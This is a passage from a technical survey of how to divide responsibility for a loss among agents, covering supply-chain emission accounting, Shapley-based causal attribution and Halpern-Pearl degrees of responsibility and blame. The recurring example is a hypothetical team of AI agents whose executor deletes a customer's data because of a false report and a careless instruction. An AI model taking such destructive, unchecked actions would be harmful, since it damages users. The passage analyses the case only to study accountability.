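The weights 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which satisfy all four properties of the responsibility value, fail this test. They too would divide a loss of the planner's own equally, but they give the planner 10 of the 30 units from the executor and the operator 20. Weights pass the test only if each step's weight is the same multiple r of the one before. The weights are then w, wr, wr² and so on, which sum to 1 only if w = 1 − r. Setting r = 1 − γ gives the responsibility value's weights.

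The three standard accounts are special cases of van den Ende and colleagues' measure. In the deletion example, as γ approaches 1, the executor bears the whole loss, as in production-based accounting, which for a firm means counting only its direct, or Scope 1, emissions. As γ approaches 0, the whole loss moves to the end of the chain, which is the operator if responsibility follows orders and the retriever if it follows supplies. The operator corresponds to the final consumer, and the retriever to the supplier of labour or capital.

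Van den Ende and colleagues applied their measure to countries' responsibility for global emissions and to sectors of the US economy. They found three groups, which respond differently to the discounting factor:

- Producers of emissions bear less as the factor rises.
- Consumers of emissions bear more as the factor rises.
- For an intermediary group, responsibility depends mostly on position in the network and does not move steadily in one direction.

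Their factor evidently corresponds to 1 − γ, because a producer's share rises with γ but falls as the factor increases.

In the deletion, the executor behaves like a producer, the operator and retriever behave like consumers, and the planner is the intermediary. The planner's share, 60γ(1 − γ), peaks at 15 when γ = 0.5. It is close to zero at both extremes because little responsibility reaches the planner when γ is high, and the planner passes on nearly all it receives when γ is low. The share of an intermediary k steps along a simple chain is largest when γ = 1/(k + 1), so the share of a second planner, two steps from the executor, would be largest at γ = 1/3.

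This makes γ hard to negotiate. An executor would argue for a low value and an operator for a high one, while a planner would be happy with either extreme and worst off with a value in the middle. The axioms do not resolve the disagreement because they fix the form of the discounting but not its rate or the balance between upstream and downstream responsibility.

### Where the weights come from

In van den Ende and Laplace Mermoud's supply chains, the weight on the arrow from a seller to a buyer is the buyer's share of the seller's sales. Sales figures are available, but using them makes responsibility depend on prices. Suppose a sawmill earns 90 per cent of its revenue from planks and 10 per cent from sawdust, although half the wood by mass leaves as sawdust. The sawdust buyer takes on 10 per cent of the responsibility the sawmill passes on if the weights follow revenue, but 50 per cent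 if they follow mass. A team of AI agents has no sales records, so its weights would have to come from estimates of influence.

Economists have also looked for data to determine how much responsibility each firm keeps. Temurshoev and Miller trace this work to Gallego and Lenzen (2005), whose model shares upstream responsibility between producers and consumers, and downstream responsibility between producers and workers. The model needs a sharing fraction for each sector. Lenzen and colleagues (2007) proposed tying the upstream fraction to value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus the cost of what it buys in, because they reasoned that it approximates a producer's control over its production recipe. For downstream responsibility, Lenzen (2008) proposed final demand, meaning sales to end users, as an indicator of control over where the output goes.

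An invented supply chain shows how the upstream rule works. A mine buys supplies for 20 and sells ore for 50 to a factory, which sells its product for 80 to a final buyer. The mine emits 100 tonnes, and nobody else emits anything. In the simplest version of the value-added rule, a firm keeps a fraction equal to its value added divided by its sales. The mine keeps 30/50 of the emissions, or 60 tonnes, and passes the other 40 on to the factory. The factory keeps 30/80 of those 40 tonnes, or 15, and the final buyer bears the remaining 25.

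An advantage of this rule over a constant γ is that splitting a firm does not change the total share its parts bear. Suppose the factory divides into two companies, and the first sells half-finished goods to the second for 64. The first company passes on 50/64 of what reaches it and the second passes on 64/80. The product of these fractions is 50/80, the fraction that the undivided factory passed on, so the two companies together still bear 15 tonnes, whatever price they set between themselves. With a constant γ of 0.5, the split would raise the factory's share from 25 tonnes to 37.5 and halve the final buyer's. National statistics can group firms into broad or narrow sectors, so a rule that is sensitive to such divisions can produce different results for the same economy depending on the grouping.

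Temurshoev and Miller base the retained fraction on distance instead of value added. For upstream responsibility, the fraction is the inverse of a sector's average distance from the providers of its primary inputs, such as labour and capital. If the mine's suppliers buy nothing in, the mine's own labour and capital are at distance 1 and its suppliers' are at distance 2. Of the ore's price of 50, 30 pays for inputs at distance 1 and 20 for inputs at distance 2. The average distance is 1.4, so the mine keeps 1/1.4, or 71.4 per cent. The factory's average distance is 1.875, so it keeps 53.3 per cent of what reaches it.

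Temurshoev and Miller reason much as Lenzen and colleagues do. They argue that a sector close to its primary inputs must add a lot of the value itself, so it has more influence over production and should bear more responsibility. For downstream responsibility, they use the inverse of the average distance to final users. Reorganisation can still change the shares under the distance rule, since splitting the factory as before would raise its combined share from 15.2 tonnes to 19.2. They test how sensitive their results are to how finely the data divide the economy.

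Pinero, Wieland and colleagues, in *Value added-based carbon responsibility*, use value added more directly. They divide all the emissions along a supply chain in proportion to each participant's share of the total value added, without passing anything from firm to firm. The four rules give quite different results for the same chain:

| Rule | Mine's suppliers | Mine | Factory | Final buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
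| Constant γ = 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Value added as the fraction kept | 0 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Inverse distance as the fraction kept | 0 | 71.4 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Share of the chain's value added | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |

The bottom three rows use the same prices. Numbers taken from accounts are easier to check than numbers based on a researcher's judgement, but somebody still has to judge which number measures responsibility.

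### Can a rule avoid outside weights?

Chen and colleagues criticize most models of shared responsibility for relying on externally assigned weights and taking too little account of the structure and depth of the supply chain. Their alternative, which has no sharing parameter, expands the Leontief inverse into the series I + M + M² + … and separates the emissions in trade by production layer, starting with final assembly and direct export, then direct inputs, then the inputs to those inputs.

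They compare the results with the default values in the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which puts a price on the carbon in certain imports. The default values for US products generally fall within the emission intensities of the first two layers. Those for Chinese products are well above the intensity even at the third layer. The comparison is informative about the default values, but a sharing rule is still needed. Somebody has to decide how many layers a purchaser should answer for, and stopping after two gives those layers full weight and deeper layers none.

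*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) derives weights from the paths in a network. Each path has the same total weight, which is shared equally by all the agents on it except the end consumer. In a symmetric supply chain with several tiers, this divides a loss equally between the tiers and then equally within each tier. A lone distributor therefore bears much more than each of a hundred retailers.

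In the deletion case, two paths lead to the customer, one from the operator through the planner and executor, and one from the retriever through the executor. Each path carries 50 units. The executor bears 41.7, the retriever 25, and the planner and operator 16.7 each. This calculation does not require γ or the weights 0.6 and 0.4, but its result would be the same even if the executor had hardly relied on the retriever. Treating every path as equally important is also a choice of weights, and a poor one when there is evidence that some paths mattered more.

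### Can responsibility spread without limit?

Every supplier has suppliers, so it is not obvious where indirect responsibility should end. The GHG Management Institute argues in *What is GHG Accounting?* that causal chains have no natural end, so a company could in principle report any emissions anywhere in the world. The institute sees this problem in the Scope 3 guidance and argues that accountability becomes weaker as more parties share responsibility for the same source. It considers assigning each unit of emissions only to the action that most influenced its release.

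A measure with the sum-to-total property and a positive γ answers part of this objection. A distant company can be responsible for a small fraction of an emission, but the fractions cannot add up to more than the emission. They also shrink quickly. At γ = 0.5, less than 1 per cent of an impact is still being passed on after seven steps, although at γ = 0.2 this takes 21 steps. The emitter's own share never falls below γ times its direct impact, however many others are involved.

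Responsibility is still diluted among the other agents. If ten operators had jointly set the careless goal, each would bear 1.5 units of responsibility for the deletion at γ = 0.5, which may be too little for any of them to care about. Assigning each unit to the most influential action would avoid this, but it would again blame a single agent and excuse everyone else.

Final consumers also earn incomes, so one can pass responsibility from those who buy to those who earn from the purchases, then back to those who buy what the earners helped to make, and so on. Temursho proves that this process converges when nobody keeps any responsibility along the way. Consumers in each country end up with a share of global emissions equal to their country's share of world spending, and the suppliers of labour and capital end up with a share equal to their country's share of world income.

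A small example shows why. Country A spends 80, of which its own residents earn 60 and country B's residents earn 20. Country B spends 20, of which each country's residents earn 10. Suppose B's consumers start with responsibility for 100 tonnes of emissions. They pass half to earners in each country, because B's spending is split equally between the two. The earners then pass it back to consumers in proportion to where their income came from, which leaves B's consumers with 23.8 tonnes. After another round they have 20.2 tonnes, and the figure eventually settles at 20, matching B's 20% share of total spending. It would settle there even if A's consumers had started with all 100 tonnes.

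At that point the shares depend only on the size of each economy. Two countries that spend the same amount bear the same responsibility, even if one buys steel made with coal and the other steel made with hydropower. With a positive γ, some responsibility stays behind at every step, so the result still depends on where the emissions came from.

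## Passing computed effects along a causal graph

To calculate the responsibility value, someone must first estimate or choose the weights in the influence matrix. Another family of flow-based measures uses a structural causal model to calculate the amount each arrow, or edge, carries. This amount is the part of the change in the outcome that passed along that edge. Edges in a causal graph run from cause to effect, the opposite direction from those in an influence network.

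Researchers developed most of these measures to explain machine-learning models' predictions, so the measures usually divide an effect among a model's inputs, but the arithmetic is the same for agents. Suppose an analyst makes an error of size X1 in some figures. A writer uses the figures in a report and adds an error of size U, so the report's total error is X2 = X1 + U. A customer relies on both the figures and the report, and loses Y = 2X1 + 3X2. If nobody makes an error, all four quantities are 0. If X1 and U both rise to 1, X2 rises to 2 and the loss rises to 2 + 6 = 8.

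| Edge | Effect carried |
|---|---|
| X1 → Y (figures to customer) | 2 |
| X1 → X2 (figures to report) | 3 |
| U → X2 (slip to report) | 3 |
| X2 → Y (report to customer) | 6 |

The edges leaving the two original mistakes, X1 and U, carry a total of 8, as do the edges reaching the customer. But if we assign each point in the graph all the effect that leaves it, X1 gets 5, U gets 3 and the report X2 gets 6, a total of 14 for a loss of 8. The extra 6 is the effect of the report's error, which the shares of X1 and U already include.

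### Switching edges on

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) treats the edges as the players in a cooperative game. Each edge sends the current value at its start to its end. If an edge is removed, its end receives the baseline value instead, which here is 0. If we remove X1 → Y but keep X1 → X2, the customer sees correct figures but still gets a report based on the wrong ones.

The calculation starts with every edge off and switches them on in some order. Switching on X1 → Y raises the loss from 0 to 2, so that edge gets 2. The analyst's error then passes through the report to the customer and raises the loss to 5, so the two edges on that route each get 3. Finally, the writer's slip also passes through the report to the customer and raises the loss to 8. The slip's own edge gets 3, and X2 → Y gets another 3, for a total of 6. The order makes no difference here because the equations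 are linear.

The order does matter if causes can replace or block each other. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, use a standard example from the literature on causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have hit the bottle only if Suzy's had not. Taking away either throw would not have saved the bottle, so Wang and colleagues' method averages over the possible orders:

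| Order | Suzy's hit → bottle | Suzy's hit → Billy's hit | Billy's throw → Billy's hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw first, reaching the bottle before it blocks Billy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suzy's throw first, blocking Billy before it reaches the bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy's throw first, then Suzy's reaches the bottle before it blocks Billy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy's throw first, then Suzy's blocks Billy before it reaches the bottle | 1 | −1 | 1 |
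| **Average** | **0.75** | **−0.25** | **0.5** |

In the fourth order, Billy's rock breaks the bottle, Suzy's hit undoes this by blocking Billy's hit, and then her rock breaks the bottle. Suzy's throw gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the same as Billy's. The edge from Billy's hit to the bottle carries 0.25, although his rock never actually hit the bottle.

Singal and Michailidis count the equal split as an advantage. If we leave out the hits and say only that the bottle breaks when either person throws, Suzy and Billy still get half each, so the shares do not depend on how much detail the model gives about the mechanism. But anyone who thinks that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not will see the equal split as a defect, because the split between original causes depends only on how the outcome varies with them, not on whose throw reached the bottle first.

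### Why inflow equals outflow

A cut divides the graph into two parts, with the original causes on one side and the outcome on the other. In the report example, X2 can be on either side. If it is on the outcome's side, the edges crossing the cut carry 2, 3 and 3. If it is on the causes' side, the crossing edges carry 2 and 6. Wang and colleagues require the total to be 8 for every cut.

The boundary-consistency axiom requires an edge that crosses two different cuts to carry the same amount under both. X1 → Y crosses both cuts and carries 2 each time, so the remaining edges must have equal totals, with 3 + 3 flowing into X2 and 6 flowing out. The same argument works for any intermediate node, because moving it from one side of a cut to the other changes only which of its own edges cross.

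Without this axiom, adding detail to the later part of a graph could change how much credit an earlier cause gets. Not every order of switching on edges satisfies it. Wang and colleagues use depth-first orders, in which each change travels all the way to the outcome before the next edge out of the same point is switched on. They prove that their method is the only one that satisfies boundary consistency and versions of three of Shapley's axioms. The first is the requirement on the total for each cut, the second gives no credit to an edge that never changes the outcome, and the third requires the credits for a sum of models to equal the sum of the credits for each model.

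Everything that enters an intermediate point leaves it again, so the graph shows how much of the effect passed through the writer's report but not how much of it to attribute to the writer. The responsibility value sets that share with the retention rate, γ. Assigning responsibility only to the original causes resembles setting γ close to 0, so a writer who passes on the analyst's error without checking it bears no responsibility for doing so.

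Putting credit on edges removes the need to choose between near and distant causes. In Wang and colleagues' opening example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, these affect whether the pavement is wet, and a model predicts whether the pavement is slippery. Methods that ignore the causal graph give the season no credit, while the asymmetric Shapley value, which brings in causes before their effects, gives it all the credit. Shapley Flow produces both results, at different cuts through the graph.

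Wang and colleagues tested the method on random linear graphs and on a US nutrition survey of 9,932 people. For linear models it recovered direct and indirect effects without error, while each of the three rival methods got at least one kind wrong. This was a sanity check, since effects in a linear model are just products of coefficients. In the survey, a method that used correlations instead of a causal graph wrongly made being older look protective for one person, because it had already estimated an even higher age from the person's magnesium level.

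### Dividing from the top down

Singal and Michailidis's own measure, the recursive Shapley value, starts at the original causes and works towards the outcome. In the report example, X1 and U first receive their ordinary Shapley values, 5 and 3. The 5 is then divided between the analyst's two outgoing edges. X1 would have received 2 if only the direct edge had worked, 3 if only the edge to the report had worked, and 5 if both had. The Shapley value of this game gives the edges 2 and 3. The same step then repeats at every later point.

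The result agrees with Shapley Flow here and in the bottle example. Singal and Michailidis derive it from different axioms, though:

- The flow into each intermediate point must equal the flow out.
- Equivalent edges out of a point must carry equal amounts.
- A redundant edge must carry nothing.
- Results must add up when two models are combined.

They prove that only the recursive Shapley value satisfies all four.

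Older methods can miss an effect altogether. Suppose X2 = X1 and Y = X1 × X2, so that Y rises from 0 to 1 when X1 does. Judea Pearl's natural direct effect changes X1 while holding X2 at its old value, which gives 0. His natural indirect effect changes X2 while holding the direct influence of X1 at its old value, which also gives 0. Together, the two effects explain none of the change in Y. The recursive Shapley value averages each route's effect with and without the other, which gives 0.5 for each.

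The baseline can affect the shares as much as the method does. Singal and Michailidis describe an election won by two votes to one. If the baseline is that nobody has voted, the winner's two supporters get 2/3 each and the opposing voter gets −1/3. If the baseline already includes the opposing vote, the supporters get 1/2 each and the opponent gets 0. For an agent that caused harm, the baseline could be doing nothing or doing the job properly. These can differ a great deal, since a surgeon who operates carelessly may still have done better than no surgeon at all.

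### What an agent added and what it inherited

In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) credit each node in a causal graph only with what it did not inherit from earlier nodes. Suppose train A delays train B, and B delays train C. B is not at fault for the delay it got from A, so its contribution depends on how punctual C would have been if B had added no further delay, rather than if B had arrived on time.

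To calculate this, they give every point its own noise term, which stands for everything that its listed causes do not explain, and write the outcome in terms of these noise terms alone. In the report example, U is the report's noise term, so

Y = 2X1 + 3(X1 + U) = 5X1 + 3U

The writer is now responsible only for U, and nothing counts twice. Janzing and colleagues, however, divide the uncertainty about the loss, measured for instance by its variance, rather than the loss itself. If X1 and U vary independently and by the same amount, the analyst and the writer contribute to the variance in the ratio 25 to 9, not 5 to 3, because variance squares the coefficients. Where causes interact, Janzing and colleagues average each cause's contribution over the possible orders of the causes, as the Shapley value does.

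This measure is sensitive to what the graph leaves out. If we delete the analyst, the analyst's error becomes part of the report's noise, and the measure credits it to the writer. Janzing and colleagues accept this, and compare it to crediting a whole document to the person who wrote only its last section, when one doesn't know about the other authors.

They also acknowledge that what an agent could have changed is a different and equally valid notion. If three authors each write one section, the last could have corrected mistakes in all three. Intrinsic contribution does not count such missed opportunities. It would assign none of the failure to a verifier that only passes on another agent's invented fact, whereas the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* would assign the verifier all of it.

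Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also want to separate inherited effects from an agent's own, but they divide the outcome itself. They object that Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value sum to the total only for each cut, not over all the points, and that these methods let only points without incoming edges contribute anything of their own. Their method, DAG-SHAP, switches on the edges into a point before the edges out of it. In the report example, X1 → X2 raises the report's error from 0 to 1 and gets 3. X2 → Y then raises the error the customer relies on from 1 to its actual value of 2, so it also gets 3, rather than 6. The analyst gets 5 and the writer 3, for a total of 8, but inflow no longer equals outflow.

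The objection is weaker if the graph includes U as a separate node, because Shapley Flow also gives 5 and 3 when it assigns credit only to the original causes. Wang and colleagues added such noise nodes to their own graphs. DAG-SHAP's main advantage is that it does not require identifying the noise.

Sun and colleagues make a mistake in the example they use to compare their method, DAG-SHAP, with interventions on whole points. X1 is 1, X2 is X1 plus an own part of 1, and the outcome is the larger of X1 and X2, which is 2. They report shares of 3/2 for X1 and 1/2 for X2 and argue that X1 should get more. But they calculate the starting value of 0 with X2's own part set to 0, then use its average of 1/2 in later steps, so X1 gets credit for that half. With a baseline of 0 throughout, DAG-SHAP gives 1 to each, which is sensible because the outcome always equals X1 plus X2's own part. The comparison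 still favours DAG-SHAP, because intervening on whole points would give X1 only 1/2 and X2 3/2.

In tests on synthetic data, DAG-SHAP's average error was 6.84, against 19.80 for the closest of four rivals. On US census data, the figures were 0.12 and 0.21. Sun and colleagues computed the answers they treated as correct by splitting each cause into one copy per outgoing edge and applying the asymmetric Shapley value to the copies, so the errors measure distance from their own idea of a good attribution. They did not include Shapley Flow or the recursive Shapley value in the comparison.

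### Counting paths instead of measuring effects

Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, extend the Shapley value to any graph without loops. In their graphs, points without incoming edges are individual players and later points are groups or combinations. Each point has a value, and its synergy is the part of that value that the points before it do not already account for. The method splits each synergy among the players according to how many paths lead from each of them to that point:

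share of player r = the sum over all points y of (paths from r to y ÷ all players' paths to y) × synergy at y

In the ordinary Shapley value, every member of a group has equally many paths to it, so the members split the group's synergy equally.

Forré and Jansma prove that this is the only formula that is linear, gives equal weight to each edge when players connect directly to the final points, and leaves everyone's share unchanged when a point with no synergy is removed. New edges replace the paths that ran through the removed point. In the report example, suppose we enter the whole loss of 8 as synergy at Y. Removing X2 leaves two parallel edges from X1 to Y and one from U to Y, so the analyst bears 5.33 and the writer 2.67.

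These shares are close to 5 and 3 only by coincidence. If the report cost the customer 300 per unit of error instead of 3, nearly all of the loss would come through the report, where both mistakes matter equally, but the path counts would still split it two to one. The liability rule that weights every path equally has the same weakness.

| Method | Analyst | Writer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that leaves X1, U and X2 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
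| Shapley Flow or recursive Shapley value, original causes only | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| DAG-SHAP | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Intrinsic contribution to variance, scaled to 8 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 8 |
| Path fractions | 5.3 | 2.7 | 8 |

### Agents who react to one another

The analyst and the writer each act once, but when agents act repeatedly, changing one action also changes what the others do later. It can then matter a lot whether an action would have helped by itself or only through someone else's reaction. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) measures the part of an action's effect that works through the later actions of chosen agents.

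Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. At each round an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician either accepts it or substitutes another. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the patient died, and treatment E would probably have led to survival. To find out how much of the difference would have come from the clinician's reactions, the method uses three versions of events:

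1. The AI recommends E, everyone reacts naturally, and one records what the clinician does from then on.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did, and one records the AI's later actions.
3. The AI recommends C and repeats its real later actions, but the clinician acts as in the version with E.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference between the outcome in the third version and the actual outcome. If it is large, much of E's advantage came from prompting the clinician to act differently.

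Older path-specific methods, which switch off selected edges, compare only two versions and can give misleading results. Suppose the clinician looks only at the patient's condition, never at the AI's recommendation. If we switch off the edge from the AI's treatment to the patient's condition, the clinician has nothing new to react to, and the effect is always 0. If we leave it on, the effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

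Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated treatments that failed and identified 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. They varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. At a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, an investigator who looked only at the total effect would have blamed the AI for missing a better treatment, even though most of the benefit would have come from the clinician's response. As expected, the clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, because a more trusting clinician overrides the AI less often.

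The effects of individual agents do not generally add up to the total effect, so Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the total in two stages. In one failed treatment, overriding the AI at step 10 to give vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation would have had about a 0.82 probability of saving the patient. If the later actions had changed as they would have after the override, but the override itself had not affected the patient, the probability would have been 0.374. The method attributes this 0.374 to the agents' reactions and the remaining 0.446 to changes in the patient's condition.

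The two parts always add up because the calculation inserts a midpoint between what happened and what would have happened. But the split can differ if the patient's condition is changed first and the agents' reactions afterwards. Singal and Michailidis raise this objection to a similar fix for Pearl's direct and indirect effects, and they average over both orders for this reason.

The next stage uses the Shapley value to divide the agents' part of the effect among them, and intrinsic contribution to divide the rest among the patient's successive states. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95 per cent, whereas their Shapley shares always summed to it.

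Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such a breakdown to reduce blame for consequences an agent could not foresee. In the failed treatment, the clinician might be expected to know how a drug affects a patient but not how an unfamiliar AI would react to the change. If the AI's reactions were left out, the clinician would bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for not overriding the AI. This refinement is sensible, but someone still has to judge what the clinician should have foreseen.

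A test with a language-model planner gives less support for holding planners responsible. The planner told two trained agents which objects to collect in a grid and where to deliver them. The researchers then made one agent pick up a green object instead of the pink one it had been told to fetch. The planner responded by sending that agent to the green delivery point, but the planner's share of the agents' effect was 0, and the agent that carried the object got all of it.

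This follows from the method, which holds the other agents' actions fixed while it varies the planner's, so an instruction has no measured effect unless it changes something directly. An agent that works only by giving orders will always get 0, however much its orders mattered. In a case like the deletion, where the planner contributed an instruction, the method would leave out the influence that flow-based measures were designed to capture.

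### What the calculations require

All these measures except path counting require knowing how the outcome would respond to changes, and Singal and Michailidis assume that the causal model is known. Wang and colleagues describe the graph for their nutrition data as an oversimplification based on a limited understanding of the relationships. Shares computed from a wrong graph still sum exactly to the total, so the sum can't be used to check the model.

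Even perfect records of what agents did cannot determine what they would have done, because different causal models can fit the same records. Triantafyllou and colleagues address this by assuming that the possible values of each variable have a known order, and that increasing the hidden noise never moves a variable down that order. In a simulation where they knew the truth, small errors about how agents behave had little effect on the accuracy of the estimates, but assuming the wrong order could make the estimates much worse.

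Most of the methods also require a graph without loops, but the responsibility value allows loops. Agents that send messages back and forth form a loop, which one can remove by treating each message as a separate point in time, as Triantafyllou and colleagues do with actions. The graph then grows with the length of the exchange.

Larger graphs take longer to compute because the number of possible orders grows rapidly. Ten edges that could come on in any order have more than 3.6 million orders. If all the equations are linear, Singal and Michailidis can compute exact shares in time proportional to the size of the graph. Otherwise the work can grow exponentially with the number of edges, so they estimate the shares from random samples. For one edge in a graph with three layers of seven points, 900 samples took 90 seconds. With five layers, the same number took about seven hours. Sun and colleagues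 report faster results for DAG-SHAP, which took 57.5 seconds for 100 inputs and 200 edges, using 128 sampled orders on 128 parallel threads, with an error of about 5 per cent. Triantafyllou and colleagues used only a few agents and a few dozen steps.

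## Degrees of responsibility from counterfactual tests

Under the but-for test, only the executor (E) is responsible for the deletion, even though the retriever (R), the planner (P) and the operator (O) were also at fault. If E had checked the command, there would have been no loss. Correcting R's, P's or O's fault alone would have left the other route to the loss open.

The Shapley-based measures handle overdetermination by averaging over many hypothetical situations. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead wanted a yes-or-no answer to whether a given act caused a particular outcome. Philosophers call this actual causation, to distinguish it from general claims such as "smoking causes cancer".

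### When an act counts as a cause

Halpern and Pearl also ask the but-for question, but they let the investigator change other facts first. If the operator had set a careful goal, the loss would have depended on the retriever's report, so the report counts as a cause.

A counterfactual test must limit which changes it allows, or far too many events would count as causes. In the bottle example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy's arrives too late. If we could suppose that Suzy never threw, whether the bottle breaks would depend on Billy's throw, and his throw would count as a cause even though his rock never touched the bottle.

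Chockler and Halpern (2004) set out conditions in *Responsibility and Blame* for an act X = x to be a cause of an outcome φ. The expression [Y ← y] φ means that φ would hold if someone set Y to y. To apply these conditions, an investigator splits the model's variables into W, the variables to be changed, and Z, which contains X and the variables that carry its influence to the outcome.

- **AC1:** X = x and φ. The act and the outcome both happened.
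- **AC2(a):** [X ← x′, W ← w′] not φ, for some x′ and w′. After the change to W, a different act would have prevented the outcome.
- **AC2(b):** [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values. With the real act in place, the outcome still occurs after the change to W, even if we put any of the facts in Z back to what they really were.
- **AC3:** X is minimal. This stops "throwing the rock and sneezing" from counting as a cause.

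Billy's throw fails AC2(b). If Suzy had not thrown, his rock would have hit the bottle. But his rock did not actually hit, and if we hold that fact fixed while supposing she did not throw, the bottle survives. Suzy's throw passes, so the definition distinguishes between the two throwers, whereas Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value give them half each.

Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) in 2005 because of a counterexample with the same structure as the deletion. Suppose the planner had ignored the careless goal and given a sound instruction, while the retriever's report was still false. The original definition makes the operator's goal a cause, because it lets us suppose that the planner erred and the retriever did not. The 2005 version also requires that the outcome still occur when we make only some of these changes. Correcting the retriever alone prevents the loss, so the operator's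 goal is not a cause.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) went further and allowed the investigator to hold other facts only at their actual values. Under this version, no fault of the retriever, planner or operator is a cause of the deletion by itself. The report and the instruction form a joint cause, and so do the report and the goal. Each fault is therefore part of a cause, which Halpern considers closest to what people ordinarily mean by "cause". An advantage of this definition is that it distinguishes a fire that needed both lightning and a dropped match from one that either would have started. Under the earlier versions, the lightning and the match are each a cause in both cases.

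### Counting the changes

Being a cause is all or nothing, but a voter in a landslide seems less responsible for the result than a voter in a close race. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an act's degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts one has to change before the act becomes decisive. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one more switch would change the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters is already decisive and has degree 1.

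For the deletion, the calculation is short:

| Fault | Fewest other changes that make it decisive | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Executor (E) | None | 1 |
| Retriever (R) | Correct the planner or the operator | 1/2 |
| Planner (P) | Correct the retriever | 1/2 |
| Operator (O) | Correct the retriever | 1/2 |

These degrees add up to 2.5, and those of the six voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1. It measures how close an act came to being decisive, and Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. One voter can be decisive without making another any less so. Chockler and Halpern also cite a principle of American tort law that a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because somebody else also caused the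 injury. That principle counts against making the degrees add up to a fixed total, but it also counts against giving anyone a degree below 1.

Rescaling the degrees to a fixed total would lose what they measure. If breaking a bottle takes two rocks, both throwers have degree 1. If one rock is enough and both hit at once, each thrower has degree 1/2. After rescaling, both cases become an even split. In the deletion case, the executor would get 40 and each of the others 20, and a reader couldn't tell from those numbers that the executor alone could have prevented the loss.

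Engineers can use the unscaled degree to find weak points in a system. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with degree 1 is critical, so a fault-tolerant system should have no component with a high degree. The executor's missing check is such a weak point, and a second, independent check before any deletion would have removed it.

### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends instead on what the agent believed before acting. For each situation s that the agent considered possible, one works out the degree of responsibility the agent would have, and then averages:

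blame = the sum over all situations s of Pr(s) × degree of responsibility in s

In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

To apply this to the deletion, suppose the operator thought there was a 0.8 chance (an invented figure) that the executor would check its commands. The operator also expected the planner to turn the careless goal into a bad instruction and the retriever's report to be false. If the executor checks, there is no loss and the operator's degree of responsibility is 0. If it doesn't, everything happens as it did and the degree is 1/2. The operator's blame is therefore 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1.

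If the operator had expected an accurate report, the careless goal would have been decisive whenever the executor failed to check, and the operator's blame would be 0.2. The operator is more to blame for the loss if it trusted the retriever, because it then had no reason to think the loss would happen anyway.

An agent's beliefs can also reduce its blame too much. An executor that was certain of the report and the instruction would have no blame, despite having a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's actual beliefs give a blame of 0, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, and calculate blame from the beliefs a competent doctor would have had. For a software agent, somebody would have to specify what a competent agent would have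 believed.

The degree of blame also depends on whether one uses beliefs from before or after the outcome. In another of their examples, a farmer sprays insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so the expected cost of the spraying beforehand is $30. Once the neighbour has caught a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying was responsible, so the farmer's blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

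### Sufficient sets and alternative actions

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what else the agent could have done, though they accept that it matters for moral judgement. The philosophers Braham and van Hees include it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) translates Braham and van Hees's account into causal models and then replaces several of its parts.

Braham and van Hees use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. An act X is a cause if there is a set W of other actual facts such that X and W together guarantee the outcome, but W alone does not. All four faults in the deletion example pass this test. The executor's fault and the false report together guarantee the loss, but neither does alone. The executor's fault, the goal and the instruction together also guarantee it, and all three are needed.

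An agent is responsible for an outcome only if it caused the outcome and believed that some other available action would have been less likely to do so.

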